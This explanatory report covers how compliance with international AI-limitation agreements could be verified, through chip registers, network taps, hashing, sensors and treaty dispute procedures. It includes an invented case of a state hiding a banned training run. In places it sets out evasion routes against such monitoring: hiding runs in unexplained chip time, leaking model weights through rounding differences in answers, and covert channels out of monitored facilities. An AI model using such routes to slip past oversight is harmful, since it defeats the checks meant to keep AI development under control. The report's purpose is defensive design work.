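# Checking compliance with international AI agreements: remote analysis, on-site inspection and disputed findings

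## What an international AI agreement would require states to prove

An international agreement to limit AI development would be a treaty, or a looser pact, in which states accept limits on the AI systems that they and the companies on their territory build and run. Verification means checking whether a state keeps to those limits. Arms control inspectors have done this for decades by counting missiles, measuring uranium and walking through chemical plants. For AI, there are draft agreements, technical papers and some pilots, but as of December 2026 there is no binding agreement to apply them to.

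Most proposals limit the computing used in training, the stage at which a developer produces a model by running an enormous number of calculations over data. A training run is usually measured by its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Running the finished model to answer questions or do work is called inference. Training and inference use the same specialised AI chips, often in the same buildings, and this causes much of the difficulty in checking compliance.

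### Why a state would want proof

A state that stops some line of AI work loses out immediately and benefits only if its rivals stop too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If a rival signed an agreement but continued the work in secret, the damage would be the same, but the state that had stopped might not know about it.

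Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Their text is the most detailed draft agreement available. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people continue to use existing AI. Since the parties would not trust each other, one of the agreement's key aims is to assure each of them that no other party has a secret project. It also allows the United States and China to gather their own evidence. Scher and his co-authors say that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

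Whether states can check a rule also affects which rules they will consider. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that nations might be much more likely to form agreements around rules they can reliably verify. That pushes negotiators towards rules about things they can count, such as chips and computing operations, and away from rules about what a model can do, which is their actual concern.

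How much a state wants proof and how much it wants to cheat both depend on how valuable it thinks a lead in AI is. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* examines an agreement in which the United States and China must declare large training runs in advance and may not carry out undeclared ones. Both sides could plausibly want this if they expect development to continue, if neither thinks a small temporary lead would become a lasting monopoly, and if avoiding an emergency effort to catch up with a surprise matters more to them than secrecy. The article acknowledges that a large enough lead might instead be decisive, in which case each side would have the strongest reason both to demand proof and to hide a run. MIRI's draft assumes instead that whoever builds superintelligence first loses along with everyone else. A government that believed this would have little to gain from cheating,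 but it would still need to know whether the other government believed it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

In May 2026, after President Trump's state visit to China, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two countries planned a formal dialogue on AI governance (South China Morning Post, 2026). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country notify the other of AI incidents that qualify as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented this as a communication channel rather than a treaty, and that the US side kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

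Five days later, at the end of President Xi's visit to Washington, the two sides announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI-related incidents. Their official accounts nearly match, but the White House fact sheet, quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), uses Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while the Chinese state agency's version, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence". According to China's Ministry of Commerce, as reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, the dialogue falls under the two countries' trade consultations, and Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead it. The ministry said that a first session had already taken place and that the next would follow before the end of November. It is unclear whether that session happened.

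An incident channel differs from verification because the state that had the incident decides what to report, and the state receiving the report has no right to check it. The meaning of "incident" had still not been settled when the leaders met again. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether it would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

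The 19 November meeting in Shenzhen added statements of intent. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders wanted no major military operation launched without a human being involved. This would be the most substantive US-China understanding on AI of the year, but no written statement from the talks contained it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained in public how anyone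 would monitor compliance. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI that day. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would contain, when negotiators would write them or how they would apply.

The two governments also disagree about where any rules should come from. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said in October that the two countries should discuss globally applicable rules and standards (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*, 2026). His ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Trump, in Shenzhen, rejected "any form of globalist regulation". The disagreement matters for verification because someone has to run the body that hears disputes. Three days before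 the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, over China's objections.

As of December 2026, neither state has accepted a binding limit on training, and neither has a right to inspect the other's data centres. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP before Shenzhen that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He may well be right, but researchers have started on the preparatory work, some of them jointly.

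### From a goal to a claim that someone can check

Evidence can count for or against a specific claim, such as "No training run in this country used more than 10^24 FLOP." An inspector could not check a goal such as "AI remains under human control," because two honest governments could disagree about whether a given system meets it.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses, among other subjects, how to turn goals into claims. The Safe AI Forum published the paper on 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, and its twelve authors include American and Chinese researchers. They describe three approaches to verification that they consider complementary: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Judging by their names, the approaches differ in where trust would come from. Oversight-based verification would rely on people with a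 right to look, such as auditors or inspectors. Proof-based verification would rely on evidence that the other side can test for itself, for instance by mathematical means, and infrastructure-based verification would rely on the chips and data centres that do the computing. Shih and colleagues caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and contact with the authorities and the industry.

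The claims that a state might want proved fall into four groups.

**The size of a training run.** MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither. Scher and colleagues put the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, so the ban would rule out repeating either of them. Computing power is a promising thing to check because developers cannot do without it, as *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, also argues. The chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier work takes thousands of them.

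A FLOP threshold measures danger only indirectly. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and that better algorithms and data let developers get more capability from the same amount of training every year. A state could prove that it had stayed under the threshold while its models grew steadily more capable. The draft therefore also restricts some research, and it would check those restrictions through interviews and whistleblowers, which provide much weaker evidence than a count of operations.

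States would have to prove that they are using chips for inference and not for training. An agreement that leaves existing AI in service has to allow huge amounts of inference, which could hide a training run. The two uses also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises on tasks and the developer adjusts it according to the results, much of the computing goes into running the model, as in inference. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to distinguish the two uses. Until those exist, they would give inspectors continuous physical access.

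**The location of chips.** Every other check requires knowing where the chips are. The MIRI draft forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents of AI chips together outside a monitored facility. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft relies on supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power consumption, intelligence work and other methods to find existing chips.

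**An agreement could require states to prove that they deploy only approved models.** Checking this requires knowing which model is running, and knowing how hard the chips are working does not help much. This looks feasible in a data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, describes a scheme that combines special-purpose verification hardware installed in data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified and that can analyse sensitive material without exposing it. The report is pessimistic about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices in sensitive fields such as weapons, because it sees severe political obstacles there. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI seems to fall close to this second category. Proof that a human took part in a decision would have to come from inside weapons and command systems, which militaries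 are reluctant to open to outsiders. The only substantive point the two leaders have reportedly agreed on is therefore among the hardest to verify, while training limits, which look easier to verify, are not on their agenda.

### Correct declarations and complete ones

In practice, a state would declare its data centres, chips and large training runs, and others would check that the declaration is both correct and complete. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the agreement requires. If a state carries out six large runs and accurately describes only five of them, its declaration is correct but incomplete.

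Correctness is easier to check than completeness, because the checker can pick a run from the declaration and compare it with the logs. To check completeness, the checker must establish that no runs were left out. One way is to count the chips in a building and account for what each of them did in every hour, which leaves no time for a hidden run. Checking completeness within that building then means checking that these records are correct. This method doesn't cover buildings that the state never declared, so the checker has to look for those by searching for chips.

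### An invented case: States A and B

A hypothetical case shows the scale of the problem. States A and B have signed an agreement that uses MIRI's two thresholds. Neither may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP, and each must declare every run above 10^22 FLOP. The second rule is milder than the one in the MIRI draft, which requires approval for such runs. State A declares a data centre of 10,000 H100-equivalents.

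Suppose that each H100-equivalent delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in training, roughly 40% of an H100's rated peak at 16-bit precision. The time that a run takes is its size divided by the number of chips times this rate:

| Chips used for the run | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (the whole data centre) | 42 minutes | 2.9 days |
| 320 | 22 hours | 90 days |
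| 16 (the most that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored sites) | 18 days | 5 years |

Over a quarter of 90 days, the whole data centre can perform about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. A run that just reaches the ban uses about 3% of that. State A could complete it in about three days on all 10,000 chips, or over the full quarter on 320 of them while using the other 9,680 exactly as declared. Records that leave 5% of the chip time unexplained could therefore hide a banned run, but idle machines, repairs and crashed jobs could plausibly produce a gap of that size in a data centre that complies with the ban. Lower-precision arithmetic is faster, so a banned run that used it would take up an even smaller share of the chip time.

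The bottom row of the table shows that the 16-chip limit is much more effective for the ban than for the lower threshold, above which runs must be declared. A cluster small enough to go unmonitored would have to keep a run going for five years to reach the ban's threshold, but it could pass 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks. B can hope to verify the ban with fair confidence, but it will probably have to accept more doubt about compliance with the duty to declare.

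In one quarter, some of A's records fail a check, and B suspects a hidden training run. The records are part of A's compliance record, which consists of the logs, declarations and inventories that a state uses to show it kept to the agreement. A log might not match its commitment, a short digital fingerprint (or hash) that A handed over when it made the log and that reveals later changes. Or re-execution, which means running a recorded computation again, might have given a different result from the recorded one. Either failure could come from a concealed training run or a software fault.

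A is now the inspected state, often called the "prover" in the technical literature, and B is the requesting state, often called the "verifier". B already has its national technical means, which are its own satellites, signals interception and other sensors. These may show that the building is drawing power, which neither state disputes. B can ask for remote analysis, which examines records, sensor data or satellite images without sending anyone to the site. It can also take the matter to a neutral body, an organisation or panel that neither side controls alone. If the question is still unresolved, B may want an on-site inspection, in which people with a right to examine the equipment, records and staff visit the facility. A challenge inspection is a visit outside the routine schedule that a state requests because it suspects a violation. A will want managed access, which means agreed limits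 on what the visitors see, to protect secrets unrelated to compliance. The MIRI draft has its own provisions for disputes, inspections and penalties.

Those who examine the evidence can reach two kinds of result. A technical finding states what the evidence shows, for example that 40 logs do not match their commitments. A determination is a formal decision on whether state A broke the agreement. State B wants a determination but does not yet have even a technical finding that state A accepts.

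## How a compliance record is made and secured

State B needs a record that State A fixed before either side knew what the dispute would be about, because A could otherwise rewrite its logs after hearing of the complaint. But A will not give a rival a running copy of its data centre's traffic, which contains customers' messages, business secrets and sometimes whole models. Instead, B receives a fingerprint of all the traffic as it happens, while A keeps the contents and must produce them later if B asks.

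### From the cable to the stored hash

Naci Cankaya's *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026) describes such a system in detail. Cankaya published it as a working draft so that engineers and security experts could point out its mistakes. The equipment would attach to existing AI chips and should cost less than 10% of the chips' price, ideally less than 1%.

The draft's design divides a data centre into groups of servers, each with perhaps a few hundred AI chips, and closes every route in and out of a group except for monitored links. Each link has a network tap, a device that copies the traffic passing through a cable. Taps are ordinary equipment in other industries. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, has used 60 of them in Frankfurt to capture and timestamp its trading traffic.

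Suppose that a customer sends a question to a model running in State A's data centre:

1. The question enters over the monitored link and the answer leaves the same way. The tap copies both, along with everything else on the cable, such as file transfers, administrators' sessions and other customers' traffic.
2. The tap cuts this stream into groups of packets, the small units in which networks send data, and computes a hash of each group. Its circuits are fixed and very simple. They cannot tell where an answer begins or ends, and nobody can reprogram them.
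3. The hashes leave the building over an optical fibre. The tap does not even add the time, because the last digits of a timestamp could carry a hidden message. Each state notes the time when a hash arrives.
4. A splitter on the fibre gives both states the same hashes, and both store them. A also recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap has sent out nothing else.
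5. A keeps the plain data, or whatever it needs to reproduce the data exactly, and writes a manifest, which is a list of claims about what each stretch of traffic was.

A manifest entry might label one series of hashes as covering the answer to a prompt and the next as covering a file download. The version that B receives could contain only these labels, while a private version could also contain the text of the answer and intermediate results of the computation. The labels help B choose what to ask about, but B does not have to trust them, because A must back up whichever entry B picks with data that matches the hashes. Computers belonging to each side would check the data in a sealed room inside A's data centre, re-executing the computation if necessary, and release only a verdict in an agreed form.

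A commenter on the draft suspected that A could still exploit its control over how its work maps onto the hashes, which seems a fair worry. Cankaya partly answers it by saying the two states must agree on a fixed rule for how much traffic goes into each hash, but nobody has yet worked out the best rule.

### What a hash gives away

The widely used hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 64 characters, called a hash. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. If A gives B the first hash in March and produces a file containing "Hello" in June, the recomputed hash will not match. B then knows that the file changed, though not who changed it or why. There is no known practical way for A to construct a harmless file with the old hash. There is also no known way to run the function backwards and get from 2cf24dba to the word.

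However, B could guess the word by hashing every entry in a dictionary, and would find "hello" almost at once. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much text B could recover this way. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a chatbot service often sends its answer one token at a time. If the model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, B could compute the hash of every possible one-token message in advance and look up what A's model had written. Unpredictable details in the messages, such as the exact time, would prevent this, but a standard format might leave them out. A single chip as fast as those used to mine Bitcoin could try 5.2 × 10^20 hashes in a month, enough to recover up to about seven tokens of ordinary text. A simple remedy is to put at least ten tokens in each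 message or to compute each hash over, say, 100 packets.

The amount of traffic each hash covers also determines how much A must retrieve when B asks about one. In an example from the paper, each hash covers 150 packets, each packet carries one token, and the model gives two answers of 120 and 70 tokens. The first hash then covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second, and the remaining 40 tokens fall under the next hash. If B asks about the first hash, A has to produce both prompts as well as the first answer and the start of the second, so it needs an index that links every hash to the traffic it covers. Larger groups mean fewer hashes to store but more work for each query. With one hash per month, A would have to reproduce a month of traffic to answer a single question.

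Storage is not a serious obstacle. Cankaya and his co-authors assume 100,000 chips that run at full capacity all year and send every token in its own bulky message. These chips would produce about 1,260 petabytes of output and 200 petabytes of hashes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Hard drives for the output would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. On the same wasteful assumptions, State A's 10,000 chips would produce about 31 petabytes of output and 5 petabytes of hashes in the disputed quarter.

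### Doing without a processor that both sides trust

Each state would suspect a tap that the other had built, because the tap handles A's secrets unencrypted and B relies on it for evidence. A chip that both states trusted would solve the problem, but Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control researchers tried for three decades to build trusted electronics for treaty verification and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits. An attacker in the factory can sabotage a chip without adding any components, by changing the chemical impurities in its silicon, and the change would be very hard to find even with an electron microscope.

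Cankaya and colleagues avoid the need for such a chip by letting each state check the other's equipment. B supplies the processor that computes the hashes. A passive splitter, little more than strands of glass fused together, sits on the outgoing fibre and sends A an identical copy. A computes the same hashes itself, so it would notice if B's processor had added anything. B might also have built the processor to hide signals in the timing or other properties of the light, so A's equipment receives the hashes and resends them on a fixed schedule. A second splitter lets B check that A has not changed them.

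A could hide messages as well, in the ordinary traffic leaving the building. Every packet has a header with fields such as port numbers, and some of these fields have to be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack the connection. Whoever chooses the values could use them as a code. The design therefore overwrites them with random numbers that the two states generate together. Suppose that A's device commits to the bits 1011 and B's device to 0110. Only then do both reveal their numbers, and the system writes a 1 wherever the two differ, which gives 1101. Since each side had to commit before it saw the other's number, neither could steer the result. (The real numbers would be much longer.)

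Nobody has built the complete device. The team ran a simulation in Python, which processed about 39 megabits per second. A single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second, roughly 2,500 times as much. This gap somewhat overstates the difficulty, because other researchers have built equipment that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits per second, and fast hashing hardware is well understood. Cankaya and his co-authors expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months. The case for the design's security will remain theoretical until someone builds the device and specialists try to defeat it.

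The largest known leak is through the model's answers. Chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so a check by re-execution may have to tolerate small differences, and State A could use these to hide about 0.1 bits in each token. At full capacity, 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. With its 10,000 chips, State A would need about 46 days, still well within the quarter. These are worst-case figures, in which State A controls all the output. More exact re-execution could push the leak towards zero.

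B suspects a training run, but the design is better suited to monitoring inference. Chips that train a model together exchange enormous amounts of data. To monitor training, the states would have to draw the boundary around the whole cluster or tap its internal cables, and it is still unclear whether passive splitters work reliably on those cables at realistic speeds. A banned 90-day run on 320 of A's chips could fit inside one group of servers. The taps would record data going in and perhaps a model coming out, but not the exchanges between the chips. B's best clue would be that the group had produced too few answers for its number of chips. Cankaya and his co-authors acknowledge that taps at the boundary make it hard to get the results of a hidden run out of the building but do not directly prevent the run.

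### Registers, chips and sensors

B can compare the traffic record with a register of chips. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues requires each party to submit a register within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. It must list the location, type and quantity of the AI chips in every larger cluster, their serial numbers where available, and the equipment that connects them. Parties must update the register at least every 90 days and give at least 14 days' notice before moving any chips. As a precedent, the START I treaty of 1991 included a classified agreement on exchanging the coordinates and site diagrams of declared strategic arms.

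The 90-day interval is uncomfortably long in the invented case. If 320 chips left A's data centre just after one update and returned just before the next, they could run for almost exactly the time needed to reach the ban's threshold. The move would break the rule on advance notice, but the two registers would look the same. The inspections that the draft allows between updates would have to catch it.

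Keeping track of chips is easier than searching for secret data centres, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). The chips come from a narrow supply chain, while a hidden building may be difficult to detect, and new training methods allow several small sites to work together as one large one. Inspectors could begin straight away by counting chips and installing cameras. Chips could also confirm their location by answering signals from servers around the world, because the reply cannot travel faster than light and its delay therefore limits how far away the chip can be. This depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

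Chips could also, in principle, record what they compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that start only with approved system software and then sign a certificate for each piece of work, stating which code and data produced which result. These certificates would give a more direct view of the computation than any outside device could. But the inspected state owns the chips, and the requesting state may not trust the companies that designed and made them. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading manufacturers' chips. Manufacturers typically cannot repair hardware flaws after production, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

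Separate sensors avoid this problem because the states can add them to existing chips and choose a simple design that both have examined. A power meter, for example, could show that chips used more electricity than the declared work required. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that power use alone does not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that no published study has measured how often the method raises false alarms. In State A's case, a banned run could use as little as 3% of the quarter's computing, and a rough estimate from electricity use could easily miss it.

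Cankaya adds an optional memory test. B's device would fill a server's memory with random data and then request pieces of it at short notice, to show that no room was left for another program. However, nobody is known to have shown that such a test can distinguish one server's memory from a neighbouring server's over a network.

### Which records could fail together

B would be much more confident if several kinds of evidence agreed, provided that one trick could not defeat them all. Baker and colleagues group the options into six layers that they call "largely independent". Each layer, if fully developed, should be able to show by itself that a state's declarations are correct and complete and that the declared work follows the rules. Their study is a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, and draws on 18 expert interviews. It had not been formally peer reviewed.

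| Layer | What the evidence depends on | Weakness it shares with another layer |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips' designers, manufacturers and system software | Older chips without the features have to be found by other means |
| Network taps | Access to the cables and devices that both states have examined | Needs secure computers for the analysis, as sensors do |
| Physical sensors, such as power meters | Accurate measurements, combined with re-execution | Needs secure computers for the analysis, as taps do |
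| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who know of a violation and report it | A small, loyal group could defeat interviews too |
| Interviews with staff | Staff who cannot lie convincingly | A small, loyal group could defeat whistleblower programmes too |
| National intelligence | The requesting state's own sources | Few, but other states have trouble checking the evidence |

The most clearly separate sources of evidence are chips, outside devices and people. A secret flaw in A's chips would not change what a tap copies from the cable, and neither the flaw nor the tap affects what an engineer might tell an inspector. There is still some overlap, because B may want to use the same model of chip to repeat A's computations, and a hidden flaw could then distort the check as well as the original.

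Taps and sensors are less independent than they appear in the table. Baker and his co-authors count taps as a strong guarantee on their own only if they capture all the communication between chips, which would require manufacturers to redesign hardware right next to the chips. Taps further away, like those at the edge of Cankaya's server groups, would mainly support re-execution, on which the sensor layer also relies. In an early agreement, B should probably treat taps and sensors as two parts of one layer, because both would lose much of their value if re-execution proved unreliable.

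### What exists so far

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research and development. Teams have since started assembling some of them. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes two projects under way in mid-2026. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, was building a pilot that combines network taps with re-execution on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, was running a test site with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. At that site, a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures.

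Lucid's arrangement is the more informative kind of test, since a state that wanted to cheat would also attack the system. Amodo gave no results for either project, and it develops the technology, so it has an interest in making the field look promising. Both projects are also much smaller than the systems they are meant to represent. An H200 server usually holds eight chips, so even a full rack would contain well under 1% of the number in State A's data centre. Cankaya and colleagues argue that small demonstrations are still almost fully representative, because a larger installation would mostly repeat the same parts. This is plausible for the electronics but less convincing for guarding a building full of cables, which they expect to become a main difficulty at full scale.

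Ansari rates 20 hardware-related methods by how close they are to use. Physical inspection and rough power monitoring are ready now, and registers of chips need engineering but no new science. Registration is easier because fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced chips as of 2023. Chips that count their own operations still need research, even though Nvidia's H100 already has internal counters that do this. Those counters are meant for finding faults, and the software that controls the chip can access them, so a state could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

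The ratings do not cover network taps separately, so Cankaya's list of unfinished work is a better guide to them. Nobody has built the traffic-cleaning part in the kind of fixed circuits that a treaty would probably require. Nobody has settled how to install the taps securely, how to power them, or how they could raise an alarm that the inspected state cannot suppress. If two governments signed an agreement now, they could start with registers, inspectors and electricity meters, but the continuous record of hashes would have to come later.

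### Gaps from the first day

Even a finished system would leave some things out of the record. Taps capture only what passes through them, so a single overlooked cable would give A an unmonitored route out of the building. Inspectors can look for cables, but radio signals and signals sent through the power lines are harder to exclude. Cankaya and colleagues aim only to keep such hidden channels below a few kilobits per second. At one kilobit per second, A would need about 250 years to send out a one-terabyte model, but could send a short answer or a stolen password in seconds. They set no limit on hidden messages entering the data centre, and A could hide instructions or training data in what look like customers' questions.

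Data can also go missing. If A loses the plain data behind a hash, B holds a hash that nobody can match to anything. Cankaya's draft treats this as an outright failure of the check, whether the cause was a broken disk or deliberate deletion, so A has good reason to keep spare copies. If a tap stopped working, B would notice that the hashes had stopped arriving, but no later analysis could establish what had crossed the link in the meantime.

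AI chip failures also make the record harder to interpret. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. At that rate, State A's chips would fail about 430 times in a quarter. Each failure could leave an unfinished job or a truncated answer in the record, and State A could fake a few more failures without arousing suspicion.

Chips that A never declared leave no trace in the record. If A had held back 320 chips before submitting its first register, B's suspicion would be right even if every hash from the declared data centre matched. Replying to a commenter, Cankaya agreed that this was a very important problem, but left it outside the scope of the design and called the solutions more political than technical. Baker and colleagues propose tracking chips from the factory to their destruction and inspecting random samples. That would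 work best for chips made after an agreement, while those already sold would have to be traced after the fact.

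## How a disputed record reaches a neutral body

Suppose 40 of State A's logs do not match the hashes State B has stored. A broken disk might explain all 40, and B would find a public accusation of cheating hard to take back, so arms control treaties tend to provide a series of steps. B first asks A about the mismatch, and A has a fixed time to answer. If the answer does not satisfy B, B refers the matter to a body the treaty has created, and experts examine the records. Finally, B can ask for an inspection, which some treaties allow without the earlier steps.

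### The steps in the MIRI draft

Article XI of the draft by Scher and colleagues contains a short version of this procedure. B notifies A of its concern and informs the Executive Council, which governs the agreement, and the Director-General, who heads its technical body. A must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. If the matter remains unresolved, B may ask the Council to help clarify and adjudicate it, and may include a request for a challenge inspection. The Council then shares any relevant information it has. It may also have the technical body compile further documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.

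In the invented case, B would list the 40 hashes in its first message. A might reply that a storage fault had damaged the logs, and attach repair records and backup copies that do match. That would probably end the dispute. If A had no backups, B could not test the explanation and would go to the Council.

The draft gives A little room to admit a mistake quietly, because the Council and the Director-General hear of every formal query from the start. B can still telephone A first, and it would be sensible to do so. A more serious problem is that Article XI sets no time limit for the Council or the technical body after the fifth day. Scher and colleagues say they chose deadlines of hours and days in the hope that states would wait for a ruling before acting on their own, which under their draft could mean sabotage or even military strikes. A quick reply from A does not serve that aim if the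 ruling can take months.

### Deadlines in earlier treaties

Scher and his co-authors borrowed much of Article XI from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a state has ten days to answer a query. It must send enough information to settle the doubt and explain how the information does so. The MIRI draft requires only "clarification", so A could meet its deadline with a letter that explained nothing.

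B can also put its question through the convention's Executive Council, which has 24 hours to forward it and another 24 hours to pass back the reply. If B finds the reply inadequate, the Council can ask for more and have a group of experts examine all the available data. The experts come from the organisation's staff, or from elsewhere if it lacks the right people, and write a factual report. B can then request a special session of the Council. If B still has doubts 60 days after it first went to the Council, it can ask for a special session of all the member states. Throughout this process, B keeps its right to request a challenge inspection.

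Scher and colleagues cut the ten days to five because digital developments spread quickly, and they suspect five may still be too many. The *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996) already requires a state to answer a direct query within 48 hours. A query through that treaty's council takes up to four days, including forwarding.

The test-ban treaty also runs some steps at the same time. When a state requests an on-site inspection, the Director-General asks the other state for an explanation, due within 72 hours, while staff prepare the inspection. The council decides within 96 hours of the request, and the inspectors must arrive within six days of the request. The accused state therefore gets a last chance to explain itself without delaying the inspection. An AI agreement could copy this overlap with different deadlines. However, the treaty has never entered into force, so states have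 not used the timetable in a real dispute.

The United States and the Soviet Union had a much looser arrangement for their missile agreements. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Standing Consultative Commission* (1972) provided for at least two sessions a year, and extra ones "as soon as possible" if either side asked. The two commissioners could send each other messages between sessions, but neither had a deadline for replying. A background note reprinted in Russian Life (2008) records that both governments used the commission to raise questions. Missile defences took years to build, so a slow answer probably did little harm.

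| Agreement | Time to answer a direct query | Time to answer through a council | Next step if doubts remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | 36 hours to acknowledge, 5 days to clarify | No deadline | Documents and closed sessions through the technical body |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 10 days | Up to 12 days, with forwarding | Expert group, special session of the council, then a session of all members |
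| *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* | 48 hours | Up to 4 days, with forwarding | Further clarification, then a meeting of the council |
| Standing Consultative Commission | No deadline | No council | Further talks between the two commissioners |

### A banned run could end before the first reply

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations. They assume the chips run at half their peak speed and use 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster and less precise than the 16-bit arithmetic assumed so far for State A. The ban's threshold is 100 times higher, so 16 chips would need 730 days to reach it. State A has 625 times as many chips. If the work divided perfectly among them, A could complete a banned run in about 28 hours, eight hours before it had to acknowledge B's message. With 16-bit arithmetic, the run would take 2.9 days and end two days before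 the clarification was due.

The time limits in the older treaties would work no better. A could finish a run and start another within the 48 hours that the test-ban treaty allows, and complete eight within the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

The run lasts past the five-day deadline only if A uses fewer than about 2,300 chips. On 320 chips, it would take about 36 days at the draft's speed, which would leave B a month to interrupt it after A's clarification if B sent its query on the first day. B is unlikely to query that early, because it tests samples of records that it already holds and might not find the mismatch until weeks after the work took place.

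The runs that B could interrupt would also be the hardest for it to notice. To finish in 28 hours, A would have to take all 10,000 chips from customers, and B would see the flow of hashed answers collapse or change oddly. A slower run on 320 chips would use only about 3% of the data centre, and B might see nothing unusual. Shorter deadlines would therefore help mainly against slow, well-hidden runs, and only if B had another way to spot them early.

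### What could happen while B waits

One remedy is for the query itself to trigger duties, without a vote. The most obvious duty is to preserve data, because B cannot check a hash once A has deleted the record behind it.

Preserving the data costs little. At the disk prices Cankaya and colleagues assume, the 31 petabytes that A's chips could produce in a quarter would fit on about €550,000 worth of hard drives. It would be reasonable to require A to keep everything before any dispute arises. The duty should also cover the disks inside the server groups. Since the taps miss the traffic between chips, the copies of a half-trained model saved on those disks may be the only direct trace of a hidden run.

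Pausing the data centre would protect B better but harm A far more. Five idle days would lose A about 6% of its computing for the quarter, and B could send repeated queries just to slow its rival down. A narrower order could pause only the server group whose logs had failed, perhaps a few hundred chips. An agreement could also block large data transfers out of the building during the dispute. Even after a run had finished, this would make it harder for A to move the new model elsewhere, though A could still use it on site.

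The MIRI draft grants some of the necessary powers, but not where B needs them. The technical body can pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour. Scher and colleagues seem to have intended this power for declared runs. Any Council member can veto the technical body's decisions. Officials may also watch a suspected site and search vehicles leaving it, but only after the Council calls for an inspection.

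Another clause in the draft offers a better model. It lets the Director-General change the training thresholds immediately when delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. A preservation order or a partial pause could work the same way. A would then need to win support to lift it early, and B would need to win support to extend it.

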